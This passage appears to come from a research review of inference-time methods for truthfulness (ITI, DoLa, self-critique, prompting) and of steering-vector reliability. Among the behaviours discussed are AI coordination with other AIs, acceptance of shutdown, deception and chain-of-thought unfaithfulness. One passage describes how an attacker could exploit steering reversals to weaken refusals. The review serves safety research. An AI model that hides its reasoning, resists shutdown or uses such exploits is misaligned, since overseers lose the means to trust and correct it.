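| LoRA | 100 | 59.0 | 49.0 | −10.0 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 200 | 61.0 | 73.0 | +12.0 |
| Self-critique | 817 | 61.1 | 64.1 | +3.1 |

Sampling at temperature 0.3 gained 2 points on 100 questions and 1 point on the full set of 817. Other results changed more. Self-critique, in which the model revises its first answer, gained 12 points on 100 questions and 3.1 on the full set. TRACE-LD gained 1 point on 100 questions but lost 2 on the full set.

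Contrastive decoding shows why the score needs to measure both truth and informativeness. As Sun raised the method's weight from 0.1 to 2.0, informativeness fell from 76% to 42%, while the truth rate stayed between 84% and 93% without a trend. The share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 66% to 40%. Most of these settings had only 50 questions each, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

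### Sampling error and paired comparison

If a model gets a share p of n questions right, and the questions are a random sample of those we care about, the standard error of its score is

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. At a score of 60%:

- with 100 questions, SE = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 4.9 points, and the interval is ±9.6 points
- with 817 questions, SE = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 817) = 1.7 points, and the interval is ±3.4 points

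Comparing two models on separate sets of questions is even less precise, because both scores contain this error. The interval for the difference is √2 times as wide, or ±13.6 points with 100 questions each and ±4.8 with 817 each.

Using the same questions for both narrows the interval. A hard set of questions lowers both scores together, so its effect largely cancels in the difference. Only the questions on which the two verdicts differ contribute. If the new method wins W of these and loses L, then

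change = (W − L) / n

SE ≈ √(W + L) / n

Temperature 0.3 beat greedy decoding on 61 questions and lost on 53. They tied on the other 703, which add nothing to the change or its standard error. The change is 8/817, or 1.0 point, with a standard error of √114/817, or 1.3 points, so the interval is ±2.6 points instead of ±4.8. The same calculation gives about ±2.6 points for one comparison in *A mini-project for the Neel Nanda MATS track*, a 2025 project on ITI and abstention, where 109 of 790 verdicts changed.

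*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers report such question-by-question differences with their standard errors. When nobody has published the wins and losses, readers can estimate the error using a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). On many benchmarks, the paired error between two models is about as large as the error in one model's score. For 817 questions, this is about ±3.4 points. Sun's paired intervals were slightly narrower, at ±2.5 to ±3.0, presumably because both sets of answers came from the same underlying model.

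Wang also distinguishes between two kinds of noise. One comes from generating different answers to the same questions, and the other comes from which questions were sampled. Repeating a run with new seeds measures only the first. Sun's three greedy runs on 100 questions scored 59%, 61% and 58%, and the conference version of the paper calls the resulting ±1.3 points a "noise floor". The standard error from sampling 100 questions is almost four times as large.

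### What the ITI and DoLa results can rule out

The conference abstract correctly reports that no token-level method improved significantly on the full benchmark, but the table includes only two token-level methods at that size, temperature 0.3 and TRACE-LD. For TRACE-LD the interval runs from −4.9 to +1.1 points, so a gain of 3 points is unlikely, but this conclusion does not extend to ITI.

If ITI changed the verdict on 14–20% of its 100 questions, as temperature 0.3 and TRACE-LD did on the full set, the interval around its 2-point loss would be ±7 to ±9 points. That would rule out a gain anywhere near the 33 points reported for Alpaca, but not the gains of 3 and 5 points that Nguyen and colleagues measured on Llama 3 8B and a Llama 2 chat model. The test detected no gain from ITI, but showing that there is none would take several times as many questions.

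The intervention may also have been too weak. Sun lists strengths (α) of 0.5, 1 and 5 for ITI, and 1 did best, while Li and colleagues used 15. These values are comparable only if Sun's reimplementation also measures α in standard deviations. IBM's *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, a notebook for a steering toolkit, follows the original formula and has the same default of 15. If Sun's version follows it too, its strongest intervention was a third as strong as the original and its best one a fifteenth. Token probabilities change roughly in proportion to α when interventions are small, so a strength of 1 would have had only a small part of the original effect, and a loss of 2 points would probably be noise. But if the code multiplies a direction of length 1 by α and not by the standard deviation, a strength of 5 could exceed the original intervention.

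A low strength may be right for a newer model. In Zhan and colleagues' sweep on Llama 2 7B Chat, ITI raised MC1 by 2.0 points at strength 1, by 6.0 at 5 and by 6.6 at 10, but at 20 the score was below the unsteered model's. Their printed formula omits the standard deviation, so their scale may also differ. On either scale, a test that stops at 5 should at least show that the score is already falling at that point, and 100 questions are too few to show this.

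Sun reimplemented both DoLa and ITI. Reimplementing DoLa made sense because the official code depends on an old software library that cannot run Llama 3. That reason doesn't apply to ITI, whose official repository, by likenneth, has included example results for Llama 3 since 2024, along with a newer version of the code that is easier to use with other open models. The best way to check a reimplementation is to reproduce the original gain first. Two teams had found a gain of about 12 points on LLaMA-7B, but that model is not among the five in the study.

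Other tests of ITI on instruction-tuned models have produced mixed results. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) reports modest gains in truthfulness and informativeness on Llama 2 7B Chat, averaged over three runs with GPT-5.1 as the judge. Zhan and colleagues, using GPT-5-mini as the judge, found that ITI raised Llama 2 7B Chat's truth rate from 33.3% to 54.6% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's from 76.1% to 57.5%. A small loss on Llama-3-8B-Instruct would fall within the range of these results.

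The seven DoLa settings scored between 58.0% and 60.0% on 200 questions, against 61.0% for greedy decoding. These seven losses don't establish that DoLa is worse, because all seven comparisons share the same questions and the same greedy score. Greedy decoding won by only two to six questions, so a few lucky answers could have put it ahead of every setting. In another 200-question run, it scored 56.5%, below every DoLa setting. The test still makes a 12-point gain, as on the LLaMA base models, very unlikely for this model, and it agrees with the null results that Da Silva and colleagues found on newer base models.

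### Prompting as the competitor

Chain-of-thought prompting, which instructs the model to reason before it answers, raised the score on the first 200 TruthfulQA questions from 61.0% to 73.0%. Even if the judge's verdict changed on 40% of those questions, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about 3 to 21 points, so the gain is probably real as measured by that judge.

To check whether the judge was rewarding longer answers, Sun asked the model to think briefly and answer in one or two sentences, with a limit of 64 tokens. These answers averaged 245 characters, less than half the length of the greedy ones, and scored 75.0%. The short version needed about half the computation of greedy decoding, while the ordinary chain-of-thought prompt needed about one and a half times as much.

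The prompt's wording matters a great deal. A prompt that cast the model as a fact-checker and told it to examine common beliefs scored 93% on the first 100 questions and 80.2% on all 817, 19.1 points above greedy decoding. This prompt nearly describes what TruthfulQA tests, and Sun rightly left it out of the main comparison. As with ITI, part of the gain may come from general scepticism.

Older models were less able to use such advice. IBM's notebook shows that in the original ITI tests, an instruction before each question warned against common myths, but unsteered LLaMA-7B scored only about 30%. A prompt is a much stronger baseline on a model trained to follow instructions, and this alone could make steering look less useful on newer models even if it works just as well.

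The gains from prompting also vary. On TriviaQA, chain-of-thought raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 75.6% to 81.2% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 62.8% to 78.8%. On TruthfulQA, it did not help Qwen, which scored 75.5% with the prompt and 76.1% without. The conference version of the paper lists a gain of 19.4 points for Llama on HaluEval, but that figure compares a score on a small subset with a greedy-decoding score on all 500 questions, and the extended version omits it.

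The critique step in self-critique may add nothing. On 200 questions, a prompt to criticise and then revise the answer scored 73.5%, the same as a prompt just to rewrite it. The prompt used for the full benchmark scored 65.5% on the same questions.

### A gain that reverses under another judge

Self-critique was the only method in the paper's main significance tests with a statistically significant gain on the full benchmark. The model first answered each question by greedy decoding, using up to 128 tokens. It was then given its answer and wrote a revision of up to 256 tokens. Llama-3.3-70B, the original judge, scored the first answers at 61.1% and the revisions at 64.1%. The 95% interval for the gain was 0.5 to 5.6 points.

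Sun had kept all the answers and later gave them, with the same scoring instructions, to Qwen-235B and GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026. The last two columns split the score changes by whether the revision was longer or shorter than the first answer.

| Judge | First answers | Revisions | Change | 408 longer revisions | 382 shorter revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.1% | 64.1% | +3.1 | +7.1 | −1.0 |
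| Qwen-235B | 50.9% | 53.6% | +2.7 | +4.2 | +1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4% | 35.5% | −3.9 | −7.4 | 0.0 |

The gain under the Llama judge and the loss under the Astra judge are both statistically significant, so sampling error is a poor explanation for the reversal. The judges' scores differed mainly on truth. After revision, the truth rate rose by 3.5 points when Llama scored the answers and fell by 3.4 points when Astra did.

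Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the longer revisions, which produced a net gain of about 29 questions with Llama as the judge and a net loss of about 30 with Astra. No judge detected a difference on the shorter revisions.

Because of the unequal token limits, the judges often saw an incomplete first answer and a complete revision. Of the 817 first answers, 595 stopped in the middle of a sentence, compared with 99 of the revisions. Three-quarters of the longer revisions were longer than any first answer. Suppose a first answer reads "Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis, but it can", and the revision finishes the sentence with a claim about a weaker grip. One judge may prefer the complete answer, while a stricter one may find the added claim false and fail the whole answer. Sun hypothesizes that judges differ in this way because longer answers contain more claims that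 could be wrong. The effect of length can't be separated from that of other changes in these data, because many of the longer revisions also open with a phrase such as "Here is the revised answer".

The reported gain depends on the judge, and without human verdicts nobody knows which judge is right. Astra isn't necessarily the better judge of these answers just because it is newer, and it may be too strict, since it fails 60% of greedy answers. An easy next test would be to give the greedy answers 256 tokens as well, which might remove the gain under Llama too.

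Chain-of-thought prompting has not been tested this way because the answer texts are lost and only the original scores remain. The short version's success makes length a less likely explanation for the 12-point gain, but the gain could still be smaller with a different judge.

### The study by its own standards

Sun turned the controls into a checklist for future papers:

1. Report how much the training and test data overlap.
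2. Use judges from several model families, and report truth and informativeness separately.
3. Try at least two wordings of the judge's prompt on the same answers.
4. Compare with temperature and top-p settings on the same questions, with the same token limits.
5. Report separate results by answer length, refusals and phrases about the answer itself.
6. Give paired confidence intervals.
7. Repeat evaluations with at least three seeds where this makes sense.

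This advice is sensible, but the study follows it unevenly. Self-critique had twice the token limit of its baseline, and the ITI comparison has neither a paired interval nor a second judge. The list also omits a step that would have helped here, which is checking that a reimplementation works where the original method did before reporting that the method fails.

The most dramatic judge result did not hold up on the full benchmark. On 100 questions, TRACE-LD appeared to gain 1 point under Llama and lose 21 under Qwen. When Sun re-scored stored answers to all 817 questions, the loss under Qwen was 1.5 points. Under Llama, TRACE-LD lost 2 points in one run and gained 1 when the judge was run again on the same answers. Every full-benchmark interval for TRACE-LD included zero. Part of the difference between the two Llama runs may come from the old scoring program, which could use a crude rule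 when a request to the judge failed.

Greedy decoding scored 58%, 59% and 61% in different 100-question runs, yet the standard prompt scored 69% in the test of chain-of-thought wordings. Shifts this large rule out comparing scores between runs, though gains measured within one run can still be valid.

The check on length and refusals also looks wrong. On 200 questions, TRACE-LD gained 0.5 points, with a paired interval from −9.0 to +10.0. For an interval that wide, the paired verdicts must have differed on about 47% of questions, almost as often as if they were unrelated. On the full benchmark they differed on 20%. Either this run used a very different adapter, or the program matched answers to the wrong questions. In both cases, the check is weak evidence on whether length or refusals explain TRACE-LD's scores.

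Sun's extended version discloses many of these problems. It lists which answers still exist and withdraws the claim that self-critique works better on larger models. That claim rested on gains of 6.0, 5.9, 3.1 and 13.0 points for models with 1, 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model may also have judged its own answers.

### Do higher starting scores explain the smaller gains?

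ITI and DoLa produced their large gains on models that scored about 25–33%, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct starts at 61%. Sun suggests that instruction tuning has already done much of what adjusting token scores could do, but acknowledges that the experiments do not test this.

Limited room for improvement cannot be the whole explanation. A score of 61% leaves 39 points to gain, and prompts gained 12 to 19 of them. A higher starting score does mean that the same proportional cut in errors adds fewer points. On TriviaQA, chain-of-thought added about 16 points for a model that started at 62.8%, 5.6 for one at 75.6% and 2 for one at 90%. These gains are equal to 43%, 23% and 20% of each model's initial errors, so most of the drop from 5.6 points to 2 comes from the third model having fewer errors to fix.

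For steering, it is less clear that models with higher starting scores gain less. Li and colleagues reported a larger ITI gain on Vicuna (starting at 51.5%) than on LLaMA-7B (starting at 30.5%). Jiang and colleagues found that their own intervention added 10.3 points to LLaMA-7B's 21.2% and 3.9 to Llama 3 8B's 32.9%, but 8.8 to a Llama 2 chat model's 51.9%, the highest starting score of the three.

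The starting score also depends on the judge. With GPT-6 Astra as judge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's greedy answers scored only 39.4%, about 7 points above the figure for unsteered Alpaca in 2023. The two figures come from different judges and formulas, so they don't show how much more truthful the newer model is. A direct test would run ITI and DoLa on Llama 3 8B before and after instruction tuning and score all the answers with the same judges. Sun's five models included both versions. If the methods improved only the base version, that would point to instruction tuning as the reason they fail on the tuned one, while failure on both would point to the newer model family or the reimplementation.

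## Steering vectors across inputs, behaviours and tasks

Researchers have tested ITI and DoLa mainly on truthfulness, but contrastive activation addition (CAA) on a much wider range of behaviours. CAA's average effects have mostly held up in re-tests, but it is much less reliable on individual questions. In tests on Llama 2 7B Chat, the steering vector pushed the model the wrong way on about a third of questions. Vectors also carry over unevenly to new tasks, and the evidence conflicts on how to predict when they will work.

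### The original results

Panickssery and colleagues (often cited as Rimsky et al.) tested CAA on two chat versions of Llama 2. They built each vector by averaging the activation difference at one layer over 290 to 1,000 pairs of answers that differed only in the chosen letter. The table shows the average probability of the answer that displays the behaviour, over 50 test questions, with the vector subtracted (α = −1), left out (0) and added (+1).

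| Behaviour | 7B, −1 | 7B, 0 | 7B, +1 | 13B, −1 | 13B, 0 | 13B, +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Accepting correction | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
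| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Most of these shifts are large, and subtracting the vector reduced every behaviour on both models. But the paper's conclusion that CAA consistently steers all seven behaviours is too strong. Adding the sycophancy vector made both models slightly less likely to give sycophantic answers, and adding the vector for immediate rewards had almost no effect on the 7B model.

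The "survival instinct" label is also misleading. The system prompt meant to strengthen this behaviour tells the model that it is happy to be turned off, so a higher score apparently means more willingness to be shut down.

### The re-test on 40 behaviours

An average over 50 questions can't show whether a steering vector had a small effect on all of them or a large effect on some. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) therefore measured the effect on each question separately. They used 40 sets of two-option questions, most of them written by a language model. The topics include religious and political views, personality traits and attitudes to power.

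They tested Llama 2 7B Chat, which Panickssery and colleagues had also used, and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They set aside half of each question set for testing and chose the layer on separate validation questions. This was more careful than the original procedure, which chose the layer on the test questions. Most sets also had 500 test questions instead of the original 50.

For each question, they took the model's raw scores for the two answers, called logits, and calculated

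m = logit of the answer that shows the behaviour − logit of the other answer

If the model chooses only between these two answers, m = 0 means a 50% chance of showing the behaviour and m = 2 means 88%. They measured m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the question's steerability. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the intended behaviour.

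All the behaviours had some questions with negative slopes, and for several behaviours almost half the questions did. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared m with and without steering on 36 of the question sets and found similar results. The vector lowered m on about a third of all questions, and on 3% to 50% of the questions for individual behaviours. This is a useful confirmation, although the study used the same model, layer and questions, and Braun had earlier written a critique of steering vectors with Tan.

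### How a positive average hides reversals

Suppose a vector raises m by 1 through the behaviour itself, but also raises the logit of "Yes" by 2 relative to "No". On questions where "Yes" shows the behaviour, the two effects add up to +3. Where "No" shows it, they partly cancel, leaving −1. With five questions of each kind, the results might be:

| Answer that shows the behaviour | Questions | m without steering | m with steering | Change |
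|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 5 | −2.0 | +1.0 | +3.0 |
| "No" | 5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Average | 10 | −0.75 | +0.25 | +1.0 |

The steering vector has a positive average effect, but it pushes the model's answers the wrong way on half the questions. All ten answers flip, five in each direction, so the model shows the behaviour on five questions both before and after steering.

Tan and colleagues found biases of this kind in real models. Steering tended to work better when "Yes" was the intended answer, and for some behaviours it worked better towards option A or option B. These two biases explained much of the variation in steerability for some question sets but left most of it unexplained for others. They appeared even though the team had randomised which option showed the behaviour, so balancing the training data doesn't solve the problem.

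Another weakness of CAA is that it adds the same vector to every input. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that CAA therefore ignores how much of the behaviour the model already shows. This could explain why steering is too strong for one prompt and too weak for another, but not, by itself, why it sometimes has the opposite of the intended effect.

The share of reversed questions overstates the harm in one respect, by including changes too small to affect the answer. A vector that only added noise would reverse about half the questions, so a share near 50% may mean the vector doesn't work. But noise is a poor explanation for reversals when steering has a strong average effect. For the six most steerable behaviours, the average rise in m was between 2.1 and 3.2, depending on how the researchers built the vectors, and 9.5% to 22.5% of questions still moved the wrong way.

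### Changing the prompt

Developers usually build a vector with one prompt and use it with others. To test whether the vector still works when the prompt changes, Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are not being watched by humans." In some tests, the instruction in the user's message contradicted the system prompt used to build the vector.

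Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompt generally remained easy to steer when the prompt changed. The rank correlation between steerability before and after the change was 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Steering was weaker on average after the change, especially on Qwen. The high correlations don't rule out a large drop in steerability, because halving every effect would leave the order unchanged.

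Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly. The correlation between the difference in behaviour and transfer success was −0.26 on Llama and −0.46 on Qwen. Tan and colleagues consider this a problem because developers often want a vector to produce behaviour that the model doesn't normally show. Their concern is reasonable, but correlations this weak leave most of the variation in transfer success unexplained.

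Steerability depended more on the behaviour than on the model. The two models ranked the behaviours similarly, with a correlation of 0.77 under the original prompts and 0.59 under the changed ones. Another layer search on the worst behaviours found the same best layer for almost all of them, so a poor choice of layer doesn't explain the failures.

### What predicts unreliable steering

Braun and colleagues looked for the cause in the activations used to build the vectors. Their first measure, directional agreement, is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation difference for each training pair. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

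If two pairs of answers have differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), the steering vector is their average, (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.95 with it. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), they are just as long, but their average is (1, 0) and the cosine is only 0.32. The steering vector then represents only a small part of each difference, because most of what distinguishes the paired answers cancels out in the average.

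The second measure is how well the two classes of activations separate along the steering direction:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √[(σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2]

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the positive and negative examples along that direction, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 2 units apart, d′ is 4 when both standard deviations are 0.5 and only 1 when both are 2.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer analysis of the same experiments, reports that both measures had statistically significant rank correlations with the average steering effect and with the share of reversed questions. But with 36 behaviours, a correlation only has to be stronger than about 0.33 to be significant at the 5% level, and a correlation of that size would be a poor guide to any single behaviour.

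Part of the relationship between directional agreement and the average effect also comes from the method itself. When the training differences have similar lengths, directional agreement, measured as an average cosine, is roughly the length of the steering vector divided by the length of a typical difference. Braun found that a typical difference was about twice as long as the vector for the most steerable behaviours, which implies an average cosine of about 0.5, and more than four times as long for the least steerable, which implies one below 0.25.

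Low agreement therefore produces a short vector, which steers the model less at the same α. Panickssery and colleagues avoided this by scaling the vectors for all behaviours to a common length, while Braun and Tan both used the unscaled averages. The difference in length could explain some of the weak effects, but not the reversals.

Better training data may not help much. Most vectors hardly changed after 150 examples. Braun also built vectors from seven types of prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. These vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no type was clearly best. Each had the opposite of the intended effect on between 29% and 43% of questions.

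Braun concludes that some behaviours don't correspond to a single direction in the model. This is plausible, but as Braun acknowledges, correlations can't establish it. The supporting evidence from trained classifiers is also weak, because Braun tested them on the same 1,000 activations used to train them. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, enough for a classifier to separate almost any 1,000 examples, however they are labelled. The classifiers separated the two classes almost perfectly even for behaviours that were hard to steer, but this is little evidence that the model represents those behaviours clearly in another direction.

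*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) continues work on these predictors by comparing steerability with several measures of separation for each combination of question set and layer.

### Fifty behaviours on a newer model

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no such relationship. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and impersonations of famous people. The correlation between the separation of the training examples and the steered model's score for the behaviour was −0.045 (p = 0.76).

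This doesn't directly contradict Braun's result. Their measure of separation was the raw difference between averages, whereas d′ also accounts for the spread of the examples. They also used the steered model's final score instead of its change from the unsteered score, and a chat model may score highly on a trait like conscientiousness without any steering. The safest conclusion is that a large gap between positive and negative examples is not enough to predict whether steering will work.

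Their main comparison was between steering and a one-line prompt that told the same model what to be. GPT-4.1 scored the written answers from 0 to 100:

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

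Steering matched prompting on general tendencies but did much worse on specific identities. Results for writing style were mixed. Steering worked for double spacing, but for capital letters it often did worse than prompting.

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a tendency but cannot supply knowledge. But the prompted model scored 89 on public figures, so it evidently had the knowledge. A single vector may be too crude to bring out the many details that make up an identity.

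The ranking of categories may also depend on steering strength. When Bas and Novak varied the strength, character types and style cues had the highest peak scores and personality traits peaked lower, the reverse of the order in the table.

The steered answers were also less relevant to the question, with an average relevance score of 44.0, compared with 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for prompted GPT-4.1. Relevance fell close to zero at the strongest steering settings tested. If the average includes those settings, it overstates how much relevance drops at a sensible strength.

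### Moving style vectors to summaries and emails

A vector that works on the kind of question used to build it may fail on a real task. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 writing preferences on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using short questions such as how to improve at public speaking. They then applied the vectors to 125 summarising tasks and 100 email-writing tasks.

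On the original questions, bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, all-caps emphasis and both formal and informal tone were among the ten most steerable traits on both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and third-person perspective were among the ten least steerable. The easily steered traits mostly affect a whole answer in the same way, while rhyme affects only the ends of lines.

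Many traits scored differently on the new tasks. Second-person narration and header-based structure transferred poorly on both models, and more traits deteriorated in summaries than in emails. Tweet style, which had been among the least steerable traits on the original questions, became much stronger on both models.

Some of these changes may come from the scoring. Subbiah and colleagues scored responses to the original questions with GPT-4.1-mini on a scale of 0 to 100, and responses to the new tasks with GPT-4o on a scale of −2 to 2. They also compared the steered scores instead of the gains over an unsteered model. A short summary already resembles a tweet, so the vector may have contributed little to the higher score for that trait.

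The original scores were probably too high as well, because the team had tuned each vector's layer and strength on questions from the same set. The study is good evidence that a score on the original questions is a poor guide to performance elsewhere, but it doesn't establish how much of the steering effect disappears. Each trait also became weaker as the team combined more vectors, up to four at once.

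### Vectors for faithful reasoning

Transfer worked better in a study of whether models mention what influenced their answers. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) added a misleading cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong option. They built vectors to make the model mention the cue in its written reasoning, and tested them on three models with 129 to 165 questions per setting.

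Like Sun's paired comparisons, their measure subtracts losses from gains. If steering makes 30 of 150 answers start mentioning the cue and 30 others stop, the net change is zero. Counting only the first group would make the vector look effective. In several settings, the team found many gains and a similar number of losses.

Only the largest model, Gemma 3 12B, improved reliably. With the professor cue, the share of its answers that mentioned the cue rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 6 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The gain on MMLU is far too large to be chance. The gain on GPQA is less certain, because the 95% interval would be about ±7 points if 20% of about 150 verdicts changed. Gemma 3 4B hardly changed on any dataset, and Qwen 3.5 9B improved slightly, and only on GPQA.

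Where steering worked, the vectors transferred well. On Gemma 3 12B, a vector built from one cue or dataset worked about as well on another as a vector built for that setting. Four ways of building the vector gave similar results, with gains of 24 to 28 points on MMLU. The size of the effect depended mainly on where the team used the vector. On Qwen, vectors built from MMLU and BBH did not help on those datasets but worked on GPQA.

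Steering apparently didn't raise these scores by drawing the model's attention to the cue and so making it follow the cue more often. On MMLU, Gemma 3 12B chose the suggested wrong option 32% of the time without steering and 35% with it. Among those answers, the share that didn't mention the cue fell from 31% to 5%. Steering also lowered accuracy by up to 7 points, and slightly more answers had repetitive or incoherent reasoning.

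The study gives another reason to doubt simple predictors of steerability. The team trained classifiers to detect from the activations whether an answer would mention the cue. Across the four cues on GPQA, the classifiers' accuracy showed no relationship with the steering effect on any model, although four cues are too few to rule one out.

### When the average is enough

For many uses, reversals on some questions don't matter if the average improves, because users experience the overall effect. A company that wants its chatbot to write more formally can accept a few replies that become less formal, because each mistake does little harm and is easy to notice. Prompts may also backfire on some inputs. Tan and Braun didn't count how often prompts do so, so their results don't show that steering is less consistent than prompting.

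The reply fails when someone can choose the inputs. Suppose steering reduces the share of dangerous requests that a model accepts from 10% to 6%. An attacker who tries 20 independent phrasings would still have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 88%. Predictable reversals are worse. If a refusal vector also makes "Yes" more likely, as in the example above, an attacker can phrase every request so that the safe answer is "No", and the vector will weaken the model's refusals.

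An average is also a poor guide when a single failure would be serious and the situation is unlike the tests, as with acceptance of shutdown. The multiple-choice questions describe such situations briefly, and the model's normal behaviour in a real case could be quite different. Tan and colleagues found that vectors transfer somewhat less well when normal behaviour differs in this way. Similarly, a vector that makes reasoning more faithful on average can help researchers estimate how often a model hides its reasons, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning behind one important decision is faithful.

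Unreliable steering can still be useful for red-teaming, the search for harmful behaviour before release. Panickssery and colleagues propose using CAA to trigger unwanted behaviour, and one success is enough to show that the model is capable of it. They also suggest that failing to trigger a behaviour with small changes to the activations could be a stronger guarantee of safety. The later results make this much less convincing, because the vector may fail even when the model is capable of the behaviour.

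## Steering vectors with settings frozen before the test

Panickssery and colleagues chose CAA's layer on their test questions. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, instead chose every setting on separate data and froze it before the final test. This is the most favourable of the careful tests of CAA. Across four models and the original seven behaviours, the average gain was almost identical on held-out questions. The harm to other abilities is less certain, and the effects were much less consistent when the models wrote their own answers.

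### Choosing the layer and strength

Raj tested Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. For each behaviour, one set of questions served to build the vector, a second to choose the settings and a third for the final test. Sycophancy had 900, 300 and 300 questions, while the smallest test set, on accepting correction, had 68. The selection rule had six steps:

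1. Build a steering vector at every layer, and scale the vectors within each layer to the same length.
2. Try every layer on the validation questions at α = −1 and α = 1, and find the layer where the two results differ most.
3. Test the nine layers around it at nine strengths from −2 to 2, and keep the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions.
4. At that layer, measure how each strength changes accuracy on three protected tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text).
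5. Discard a strength if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval shows a loss larger than the limit on any of the three tests.
6. Choose the remaining strength with the largest gain in behaviour, or leave the model unsteered if none helps.

Suppose the limit on accuracy loss is 3 points. At α = 1, the behaviour rises by 10 points and the worst interval for accuracy runs from −2.5 to +0.1. At α = 1.5, the behaviour rises by 14 points and the worst interval runs from −3.4 to −0.6. The rule selects α = 1 because the interval at α = 1.5 includes losses of more than 3 points, even though the best estimate of the loss there is only 2 points.

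Raj applied the rule to both strengthen and weaken each behaviour, with limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points, which gave 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction at each limit. A frozen setting survived if its gain on the test questions was significantly above zero and its accuracy again stayed within the limit on new questions from all three protected tests.

### Gains on held-out questions

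The gain is how far the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour moves in the intended direction. Across 109 distinct settings, it averaged 0.125 on validation questions and 0.124 on test questions. The settings ranked almost identically on the two sets, with a correlation of 0.945. The search over layers and strengths therefore inflated the average gain very little, and the layer choice in the original paper probably didn't inflate its results much either.

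The average gain was 0.17 on Llama 2, 0.16 on Mistral, 0.09 on Llama 3.1 and 0.08 on Qwen. The original results for Llama 2 7B Chat at α = ±1 averaged 0.22, so about three-quarters of the effect remained on that model. The comparison is rough because Raj's average includes lower steering strengths chosen under the tighter limits.

Fewer settings passed once capability counted as well:

| Limit on lost accuracy | Settings that steered at all | Survived both tests | Share of those that steered | Share of all 56 |
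|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 38% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 73% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 77% | 77% |

At the 1-point limit, the rule left the model unsteered in 32 of the 56 cases. Of the 24 settings that steered the model, 23 kept a significant gain in behaviour, but 9 passed the capability test. At the 3-point limit, 11 settings failed on capability and 7 failed on behaviour, with 3 settings failing on both.

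### Damage or wide intervals?

The protected tests are too small to reliably rule out a 1-point loss, so even a setting that did no harm would often fail at the 1-point limit. The low survival rate at that limit therefore doesn't show that CAA usually harms the model.

MMLU and HellaSwag each had 1,500 new questions, and ARC-Challenge had 1,172. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 2% of them, with equal chances of gaining or losing each one. On 1,500 questions, that is 30 changed verdicts, so

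SE ≈ √30 / 1,500 = 0.37 points

and the 95% interval extends 0.72 points either way. To keep the lower end above −1, the measured loss must be no more than 0.28 points, or about four questions. The harmless setting would do this on all three tests only about 41% of the time, close to the 38% in the table. If 5% of verdicts changed, it would have to score higher than the unsteered model to pass, and would do so on all three tests only about 6% of the time.

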